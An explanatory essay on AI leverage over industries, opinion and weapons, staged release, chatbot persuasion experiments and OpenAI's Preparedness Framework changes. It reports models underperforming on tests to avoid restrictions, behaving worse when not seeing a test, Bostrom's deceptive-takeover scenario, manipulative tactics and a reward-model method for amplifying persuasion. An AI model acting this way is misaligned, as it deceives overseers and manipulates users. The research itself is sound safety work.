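# Could a capable AI gain leverage over industries, opinion and weapons, and what that means for releasing it

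## What leverage means, and what a developer decides at release

A general-purpose AI system is software that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and can use them for many kinds of work, such as writing text and code, analysing documents, or operating a computer for someone. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable systems and sell access to them. The same system can draft a political message, search a program for security flaws and run a firm's purchasing. Some researchers and some leaders of these companies therefore worry that such a system, or whoever directs it, could influence whole industries, change what large numbers of people believe, and affect how states use nuclear and other weapons. One precaution under discussion is staged release, in which the developer gives more people access to a new model step by step and decides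 before each step whether to go ahead.

Whether that precaution helps depends on what could go wrong, which "leverage" describes more precisely than "power" or "influence". Leverage means the power to change outcomes that many people depend on, out of proportion to the resources spent. Someone who could halt a country's card payments with a rented AI system and a week's work would have leverage, whereas a state with a million soldiers has power but has to pay for every soldier.

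### Four conditions

An AI system has leverage only when four conditions hold at once. It must have the ability to do the task, including dull parts such as keeping to a plan for days and recovering from mistakes. It must have access to the machines, accounts or people it would use to change the outcome. It must have a direction, which can come from a user's instructions or from a stable tendency, left by training, to push towards some result. And the people affected must lack effective resistance, meaning that they can neither block the action nor undo it in time.

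In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a similar scheme for a more extreme problem, AI systems that escape everyone's control. They name three factors: capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can act through, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to a cloud-computing provider has openings that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both. The report doesn't treat resistance as a separate factor, and it counts the ability to defeat countermeasures as a capability. There is good reason to separate resistance from capability, because resistance can change while the model stays the same. For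 instance, it can grow when a software company repairs a flaw, or shrink when a hospital closes the office that used to do the work by hand.

An AI agent creates leverage only when several conditions hold at once. For example, a wholesaler might supply insulin to most of a country's pharmacies and let an AI agent allocate the stock. A dishonest manager could then tell the agent to hold back deliveries until prices rise. If the agent cannot predict which pharmacies will run short, some deliveries will be late but the price will not rise. If it can read the stock records but cannot change orders, every truck will leave as usual. If the manager is honest and the agent has no tendency of its own to hoard, the agent will use the same ability and access to deliver insulin. And if pharmacies can buy from a rival by the next morning, the manager will lose customers.

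Different people control these conditions. The developer shapes the model's ability and, through training, part of its direction. The wholesaler grants access, and pharmacies, rivals and regulators provide the resistance. A release decision changes how many people can direct the model and how many systems they connect it to, but it does not by itself change the model's ability.

Large effects can also occur without leverage. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes, though prices soon recovered. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) attributes the crash to a feedback loop that amplified ordinary fluctuations, and cites it as a warning for automated warfare. A person who learned to set off such a crash at will would have leverage.

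Resistance also takes time, and fast technical change may leave too little of it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of the last century squeezed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They argue that the reality would be worse, because technology would speed up while people and institutions kept roughly their old pace. A safeguard can then fail because it is slower than the thing it guards against, even if no one dismantles it.

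### Industries, persuasion and weapons

AI could create leverage in three ways. In the first, an AI system does so much of an industry's work that firms cannot manage without it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace staff with AI, much as a clothing maker with hand looms could not hold out against factories. Once the staff have gone, whoever supplies the system can raise the price, change the terms or switch it off. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin's collection of disaster scenarios, describes an invented company, AdvanTech, that turns an early lead into a monopoly and then uses persuasion tools to escape regulation. The first half of that story depends mainly on access and weak resistance, and does not require superhuman ability.

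Persuasion is the second route to leverage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several mechanisms: personalised falsehoods on a scale no human staff could match, the trust that people place in chatbots they treat as friends, and a retreat by confused readers to a few authoritative sources, which a few actors could then control. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that an agent that came to know a person over years could shape all of that person's opinions. Both accounts are forecasts about stronger systems, and experiments on present systems are the way to test them.

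Martin sorts eight weapons technologies by how soon AI might improve them. Biological weapons and cyberattacks come first, because much of what they require is knowledge and software. Autonomous drones, automated command and faster weapons research follow, then advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and weapons in orbit. Martin also scores whole scenarios from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for severity, but acknowledges that these scores rest on intuition. The scored scenarios are therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as estimates.

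These routes to leverage can also be combined. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a sufficiently advanced AI, because it might find and strike missile submarines, attack the satellites that detect launches, or run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons. The last of these would use persuasion for a military purpose. One of Martin's scenarios combines industry and persuasion. In it, an alliance of interest groups grows rich by dominating industries with AI, spends the money on propaganda, and sells surveillance systems to keep its gains.

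### Misuse and misaligned action

A person may direct an AI's actions, or the AI may direct its own, and the two cases need different remedies. In misuse, a person directs the AI to cause harm. A misaligned action is one that neither the developer nor the user wanted. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example of misalignment. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that location rather than collect the coin. Nobody had told it to do this, and the training results gave no sign of the error.

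Amodei points out that few people have both the skill and the wish to commit mass killing, because someone able to release a plague has usually trained for years and has a career to lose. A capable AI could give the skill to people who have only the wish. Each new user has a small chance of being such a person, so the risk of misuse grows with the number of users. Misaligned action by the model doesn't require many users, since one copy running with wide permissions inside the company that built it may be enough. Restrictions on who may use a model therefore address misuse directly, but they address misaligned action only to the extent that they also limit what the model can reach.

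### The idea since 2014

The modern form of the worry goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one chapter for an online reading group, lists the six abilities that Bostrom thought most useful to an AI trying to take control. Intelligence amplification would let it improve itself. Strategy would help it achieve distant goals and overcome opponents, and social manipulation would help it win support and escape confinement. Hacking would bring in computers and money, technology research would produce weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity would pay for the rest. Bostrom counted an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded that of the rest of civilisation combined. In his scenario, a single system first improves itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts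 in the open.

In this picture, ability supplies nearly everything else, because a system that can hack and manipulate can get its own access and overcome resistance. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Much of the growth in brain size came before humans appeared and gave no species control of the planet, and an elephant is smarter than a mouse but does not rule it. A commenter in the same discussion argued that resistance would be forceful, and that governments would close the stock exchanges if a trading AI ever began to take over the world's wealth.

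By 2023 the focus had shifted towards people. Hendrycks and colleagues named four sources of catastrophe: malicious users, competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside the organisations that build them, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Their examples require much less capable AI than Bostrom's. One is ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody built on GPT-4 within a month of that model's release and instructed to destroy humanity. It collected research on nuclear weapons, posted some tweets and got no further. The agent had explicit direction and some access to the internet, but it could not make long-term plans or break into computers.

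Amodei's scenario is close to Bostrom's in scale. He asks the reader to picture a country of 50 million people in a data centre, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. Such a country might dominate the world through weapons, cyber operations, influence operations or manufacturing. Amodei leaves open whose aims it would serve. It might have hostile aims of its own, or it might consist of obedient mercenaries, in which case the danger lies with whoever hires them. His list of candidates runs from the Chinese Communist Party to democratic governments and AI companies. Much of the argument depends on the premise, which assumes the population's ability by defining its members as better than every expert. Amodei also has an interest, because he heads a company that sells these systems to governments and other customers. But he includes firms like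 his own among the dangers and says they could use their products to sway their millions of users, which counts in the essay's favour.

### What a developer can take back

A developer with a finished model decides how much access to give outsiders. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models published with all their code and training data. Four levels are enough for most decisions. They differ in who can use the model and, more importantly, in how much the developer can undo later.

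| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | It can stop, retrain or delete the model | Anything the model has already done to outside systems; stolen copies |
| Restricted access | Chosen organisations, often with fewer safeguards than the public version | It can close each account | What those organisations have learned or built |
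| General release | Anyone who signs up | It can ban users, add filters, retrain the model or withdraw it | Text, code and plans that users have saved; businesses that rely on the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file of numerical parameters | Very little; hosting sites can take the file down | Every copy, including altered ones |

The largest gap by far is between the last two rows, general release and open weights. After a general release, the developer still runs the model on its own computers and can tighten the safeguards, meaning the training, filters and account checks that keep a model from helping with harmful acts. In 2025, by Amodei's account, Anthropic added a filter that blocks answers about biological weapons and makes up close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Users still find ways around such safeguards, and no general rule requires a company to keep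 paying for them. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards entirely, and the developer cannot see them do it. But open weights also let universities, small firms and poorer countries study, adapt and run the model without sending private data to anyone.

How well restricted access prevents leaks depends on how users reach the model. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a fictional story in which a company shares a biology model with approved researchers, and within weeks the whole model has leaked onto the internet. That can happen if the researchers have the model file, but it is much less likely if they send their questions to the company's servers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this server-based access for dangerous systems, along with checks on who the customers are.

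### The argument for staged release

Supporters of staged release seldom set out the whole argument in one place. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A developer does not fully know what a model can do, or will do, until people use it.
2. Some of the harms that a release could add are irreversible.
3. The wider the access, the harder it is to withdraw.
4. Each narrow step yields information about the model, or time for others to prepare.
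5. Therefore access should widen in steps, with a decision before each.

The evidence for premise 1 is good. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release fail to predict what a model does in the world. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could distinguish safety tests from other situations, and Amodei reports that a test model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal workings so that it no longer treated the situation as a test. Tests can also err in the other direction, since high scores often overstate how useful a model is at real work. Premise 1 therefore establishes only that developers can't reliably predict what a model will do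 after release, which is a reason for caution only when combined with the second premise.

Premise 2 holds for some harms but not others. Share prices can recover in an afternoon, but an engineered virus could not be recalled. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States within about 100 days of its detection. The table above supports premise 3, though unevenly, because most of the irreversibility comes from a single step, releasing open weights.

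Premise 4 includes two separate benefits, information and time. The developer gets information, and may find a fault while few people are exposed to it. The extra time helps everyone else, which is why Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, went first to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. OpenAI had hoped for something similar when it published GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Neither benefit is much use unless the developer is prepared to stop when the information is bad. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the four premises, that waiting does more good than harm.

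The main objections target different premises. People who trust testing before release reject premise 1. Some critics of premise 2 argue that the marginal risk is small, meaning that a release adds little harm beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Others expect society to absorb the harm through sturdier infrastructure or defensive AI as strong as the attacker's. The objection to premise 3 is that a hosted service can be switched off, so a general release may be nearly as reversible as a restricted one. Competition is a problem for premise 4. Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones at less than a year, which limits how much time any one company can gain. A small group of early users may also be unrepresentative of the public.

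The two remaining objections accept all four premises but deny that the conclusion follows. The first is that the damage may come during internal use, before there is any release to stage. The second is about the power of those who have access while everyone else waits. Hendrycks and colleagues favour restrictions, but warn that keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority could entrench that minority's rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, both within countries and across them, to keep access to the most advanced systems.

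## Experiments on how far chatbots change political opinions

Persuasion is easier to test than the other two routes to leverage. Researchers can measure a person's opinion, have a chatbot argue with them, and measure the opinion again. Since late 2024 several teams have done this with tens of thousands of people. They agree that a conversation of about ten minutes changes political opinions, and the newer models have changed them more than campaign advertisements or expert human persuaders have. The teams disagree about what makes a chatbot persuasive, and it is much less clear how large the effect would be outside an experiment.

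### The British experiments of 2025

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models (the systems that write chatbots' replies) and 707 political issues. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

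Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing. People in the treated group then had a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for a set position. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings. A 10-point effect could mean everyone's rating shifted by 10 points, or a few people's ratings shifted a lot and the rest didn't change.

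Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. When the team contacted people again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

One aim was to test whether bigger models persuade better. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion. The increase was slightly larger, at 1.83 points, among open models that had all received the same further training from the team. Among models that companies had finished themselves, there was no reliable relation. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of the same size, help explain this. The August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8.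 In a direct comparison the gap was 3.5 points, more than the 3.19 points that the team's curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The likely cause of the gap is post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from general text.

That result complicates staged release. OpenAI made GPT-4o more persuasive after its general release, without changing the product's name. A developer that tests for persuasion only when it first releases a model would miss such a change.

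Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, while those told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Two techniques that researchers had studied in human campaigners were less effective than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins with a long period of listening.

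Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, even when the model or its training drew on the participant's age, party, ideology and written reasons. This weakens Hendrycks and colleagues' worry about falsehoods being personalised. But Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, cite another team's finding that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile persuaded significantly better than generic ones. They suggest that researchers may be testing different things under the name "personalisation".

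Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims with a model that could search the web, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of two professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but the most persuasive settings also produced the least accurate claims. Under the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, against 78% under other instructions. Inaccuracy itself does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, its accuracy fell and its persuasiveness did not rise. The most persuasive settings may have been less accurate because a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine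 minutes runs short of true ones.

With the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, the effect on political opinions reached 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Choosing the best of twelve replies

Few campaigns could train a model like GPT-4o, but anyone can download a small open-weight one. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tried to turn a small model into a strong persuader. The method that worked used a reward model, a second model that scores what the first one writes.

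1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which a chatbot had tried to persuade someone, along with that person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these records to predict, from a conversation up to any given point, how persuasive the outcome would be.
3. When a new participant wrote a message, the small model drafted at least 12 different replies.
4. The reward model scored every draft, and the participant saw only the draft with the highest score.
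5. The participant answered, and the process began again with a longer conversation for the reward model to judge.

The small model writes the same range of replies as before, because this process does not train it. The gain comes from discarding the less persuasive replies. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks the replies perfectly, the best of 12 will be, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The size of the gain therefore depends on how much the replies vary in persuasiveness and how accurately the reward model ranks them.

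The small model was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. When the reward model chose its replies, its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already finished training gained much less, 0.63 points on average, possibly because their draft replies were similar to one another. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

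A later experiment, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about technique. It had 835 Americans read political texts, most of them written by AI models. Three of the five groups read texts from versions of the same small Llama model, with its tendency to refuse requests removed. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over a version trained only on conspiracy websites. Further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added nothing. Participants read fixed texts rather than conversing, so the experiment could not test the reward model's main advantage, which is choosing a fresh reply at every turn. Both teams nevertheless made a small downloadable model more persuasive at modest cost.

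So holding back the largest models would not keep persuasive AI out of circulation. But the British method also needed two things that are harder to get than the small model. One was the reward model, which ran on OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could have closed the account. The experiment did not test whether an open model could do the scoring equally well. The other was the large set of conversations with measured changes of opinion. The UK AI Security Institute does not let its researchers share such transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasion models.

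### Newer models against campaign advertisements

A 10-point effect is hard to judge without a comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models with real campaign advertisements in two experiments on 19,145 people. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate of tuition at American state colleges. Conversations with the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, while an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. This second comparison is weaker because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers adjusted a figure from an earlier experiment. These results measure changes in the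 share of people who support a policy, so they cannot be compared directly with the British averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

The earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet only about as persuasive as campaign videos. The 2026 study attributes the change to better models, which is probably right, but the conversations also got longer. The chatbots wrote a median of about 280 words per conversation in the second 2025 experiment and 614 in the first 2026 experiment, more than a half-minute advertisement can hold.

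The disagreement with the British study is also mainly about length and information. Chen, Kalla and Le copied that study's information instruction word for word and found no overall benefit. The instruction appeared to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.203, against 0.174 with a plain instruction) and Grok 4 (0.137 against 0.104), but it nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 0.204 to 0.110. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten kinds of tactic. Opinions had moved furthest where the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, which GPT-5 did unusually often under the plain instruction. Citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference.

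These ratings can't establish causation, because a chatbot may suggest a phone call when the person is already starting to agree. But the GPT-5 result comes from random assignment and is hard to explain away. The safest reading is that no single instruction makes every model more persuasive, so a test of one model is weak evidence about the next.

### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had money at stake. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments on 6,923 people, who weren't told whether the persuader they were talking to was a human or an AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The first three experiments measured opinions on British policy.

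| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

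The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect on opinions rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

Slowing the AI down did close the gap. An unrestricted model answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from volume, which supports the British account of 2025 over the American one. This also limits the result, because text chat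 suits a fast typist and the experiments did not test speech, face-to-face meetings or arguments between people who already trust each other.

Participants were poor at detecting false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to their sense that the other side had lied, and false claims were correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Together with the British result at one month, this suggests that a single conversation loses more than half its effect within weeks and most of the rest within a year.

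### Candidates, petitions and money

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing effects on votes rather than on opinions about policy. It reports experiments in which people were randomly assigned to talk with a model that backed one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The effects were larger than those video advertisements usually have. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot backing Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

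A shift of 3.9 points is well below the 10 or so that chatbots achieved on policy questions. People may hold firmer views about a famous candidate than about college tuition, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims, as Nature Asia (2025) reported in its summary. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the experiments measured their stated preferences rather than their votes.

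Other experiments measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues invited 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, participants had to visit a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

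The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. However, they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The chatbot mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign that wants its supporters to act may get more from a chatbot than the opinion studies suggest.

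Results for donations were similar. In the last of the debater study's four experiments, participants each received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Donating is a real action, but with at most £1 at stake, these results do not show that a chatbot could change a vote or a pension plan.

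### Manipulation

Persuasion by accurate facts may leave people better informed. Manipulation is more troubling, and Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define it as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason. They tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and food supplements. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was not instructed to use those tactics and was told not to deceive. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

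In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. Both versions beat the cards at strengthening opinions and at getting people to say they would sign a petition, but neither was clearly better than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion. A developer therefore can't measure a model's influence by counting manipulative phrases, because a model that avoids them can still have a lot of influence.

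The model had its largest effects on investment choices and its smallest on supplement choices. On supplements, when it wasn't told to manipulate people, it strengthened their preferences less than the cards did. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and America on most measures, so results from Western volunteers may not hold elsewhere. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious, though participants believed their bonuses were at stake.

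Cheaper tests replace the human with another model. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 13 models each held 1,000 conversations with GPT-4o, which played a user with some emotional weakness or hard decision and also scored the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models scored highest for manipulation. GPT-5.4 scored clearly lower despite similar general ability, which suggests that models don't have to become more manipulative as they become more capable. The test had no human participants, so it did not measure whether the models could change a person's opinion. Google DeepMind found that its model used more manipulative tactics with simulated people than with real ones, so scores from tests with simulated users may be too high.

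### From the experiment to the electorate

All the human experiments began with people who had agreed to take part, usually for pay. In real politics, most of the effort goes into getting people to agree to listen. Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. The experiments measure whether people accept a message they have already received, but not how many people would receive it.

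The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot about politics. One version offered a dollar for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw that version, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If 5% of those people changed their minds for good, that would amount to about 57,000 votes. The people who replied were also less willing to engage with the chatbot than the survey volunteers were.

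A chatbot's effect on a whole population is its effect on the people who talk to it, multiplied by the fraction of that effect that lasts and the fraction of the population that talks to it. In a hypothetical campaign where a conversation moves opinions by 10 points, 40% of the effect lasts until election day, and 2% of voters talk to the chatbot, average opinion among all voters on election day would shift by 0.08 points.

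10 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.08 points

A large effect in an experiment therefore becomes a shift of less than a tenth of a point across the electorate, which would matter only in an extremely close vote. If only about 15% of the effect lasts, as was found after several months, the shift is 0.03 points. Rival messages shrink it further. In most experiments nobody argues the other side, but in an election the opponent can run a chatbot too, and an equally persuasive one that reached 1% of voters would cancel half the shift.

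It is also unclear whether chatbots have a cost advantage over advertising. Chen and colleagues estimated that changing one vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. They assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect in real life, the lowest guess among 12 experts, while chatbots keep all of theirs. With the experts' median guess of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per vote. The researchers chose their assumptions to avoid understating the danger from AI, and still concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat through mass persuasion.

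The objection about reach therefore applies strongly to a campaign that has to find its own audience. Some campaigns already use AI to converse with voters by text message, but they must still compete for attention.

### When people already use one assistant every day

An assistant's supplier already has a way to reach people who consult it every morning about work, health and the news. Chen and colleagues cited an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025, and warned that the risk would grow with use. If 60% of voters used one assistant and it argued with each of them as the experimental chatbots did, the calculation above would give 2.4 points, thirty times the earlier figure.

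That number is too high for ordinary use, because people who ask an assistant for help with a tax form would notice if it kept arguing about immigration. A slight lean in how it answers political questions is more plausible. In another invented example, 60% of voters use the assistant and it moves them by only 1 point, but daily use keeps the effect from fading. The average shift across all voters is then 0.6 points, more than seven times the campaign's 0.08. The experiments measured the effect of one conversation, or at most a few, so it is unknown whether the effects of hundreds would add up or level off, or whether people would become irritated. Researchers have tested nothing close to the agents in Amodei's forecast, which would know a person for years.

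A shared assistant also shifts leverage from campaigns to the supplier. A campaign that uses a chatbot faces rivals that use them too, but a supplier whose assistant gives voters their news has no rival within those conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that even when both sides have the best models, the supplier can tilt the contest by deciding which positions a model will argue for. A small change in training could reach every user at almost no extra cost, which fits the definition of leverage much better than anything a campaign could buy. An outsider who gained control of the system would have the same power, and a political tendency that the model picked up unintentionally in training would reach users in the same way.

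Users can switch away from a biased assistant, and journalists or researchers can put the same questions to several assistants and compare the answers. Such comparisons would probably expose a crude bias quickly. They would work less well against a bias that appeared only for certain users, and the experiments give little reason to expect those users to notice it themselves.

Staged release helps here to the extent that it limits how many people talk to a new model before its developer has measured the lean. The measurement is affordable. A test with 10,000 people, split evenly between the new version and the old one, should detect a difference of 1 point, and Google DeepMind's study was about that size. Companies decide for themselves whether to test for persuasion. GPT-4o's history suggests that a useful rule would also have to cover updates to models the public already has.

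## OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its release tests

OpenAI once had a rule that could have stopped it from releasing a model for being too persuasive. The rule appeared in December 2023 in the first version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories, one of which was persuasion. A model about as persuasive as ordinary human writing counted as medium, and one that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests counted as critical. OpenAI promised not to release a model that was still above medium with its safeguards in place.

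In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its release tests in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The chatbots that beat elite debaters in 2026, including GPT-5.4, would easily have met the first version's description of medium persuasion risk, and OpenAI would have had to decide whether their risk was high.

### How a threshold binds a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", at which the company requires stronger protections. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry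 out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help.

A threshold affects a release through a fixed procedure:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has a score, set in advance, that signals a possible crossing.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reads the results. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper work such as laboratory studies.
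3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on how the harm could come about, which safeguards would prevent it, and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's top management makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

OpenAI can release a model at High only once its safeguards are good enough. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified them. Management can reject the group's advice, and OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then publicly acknowledge doing so, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

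Persuasion now triggers none of these steps. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead handles it through the Model Spec (the company's description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The limits and investigations work only after a model is in use.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected specifically to the removal of persuasion. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to a different change, the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models (existing models given further training). For persuasion, the two changes make each other worse. Further training probably explains why GPT-4o became more persuasive months after its release. Under the 2025 policy, such an update goes through the full procedure if it brings an unexpectedly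 large gain in ability, but the procedure no longer includes a test that would reveal a gain in persuasion.

### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not go through the criteria one by one. It pointed to its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

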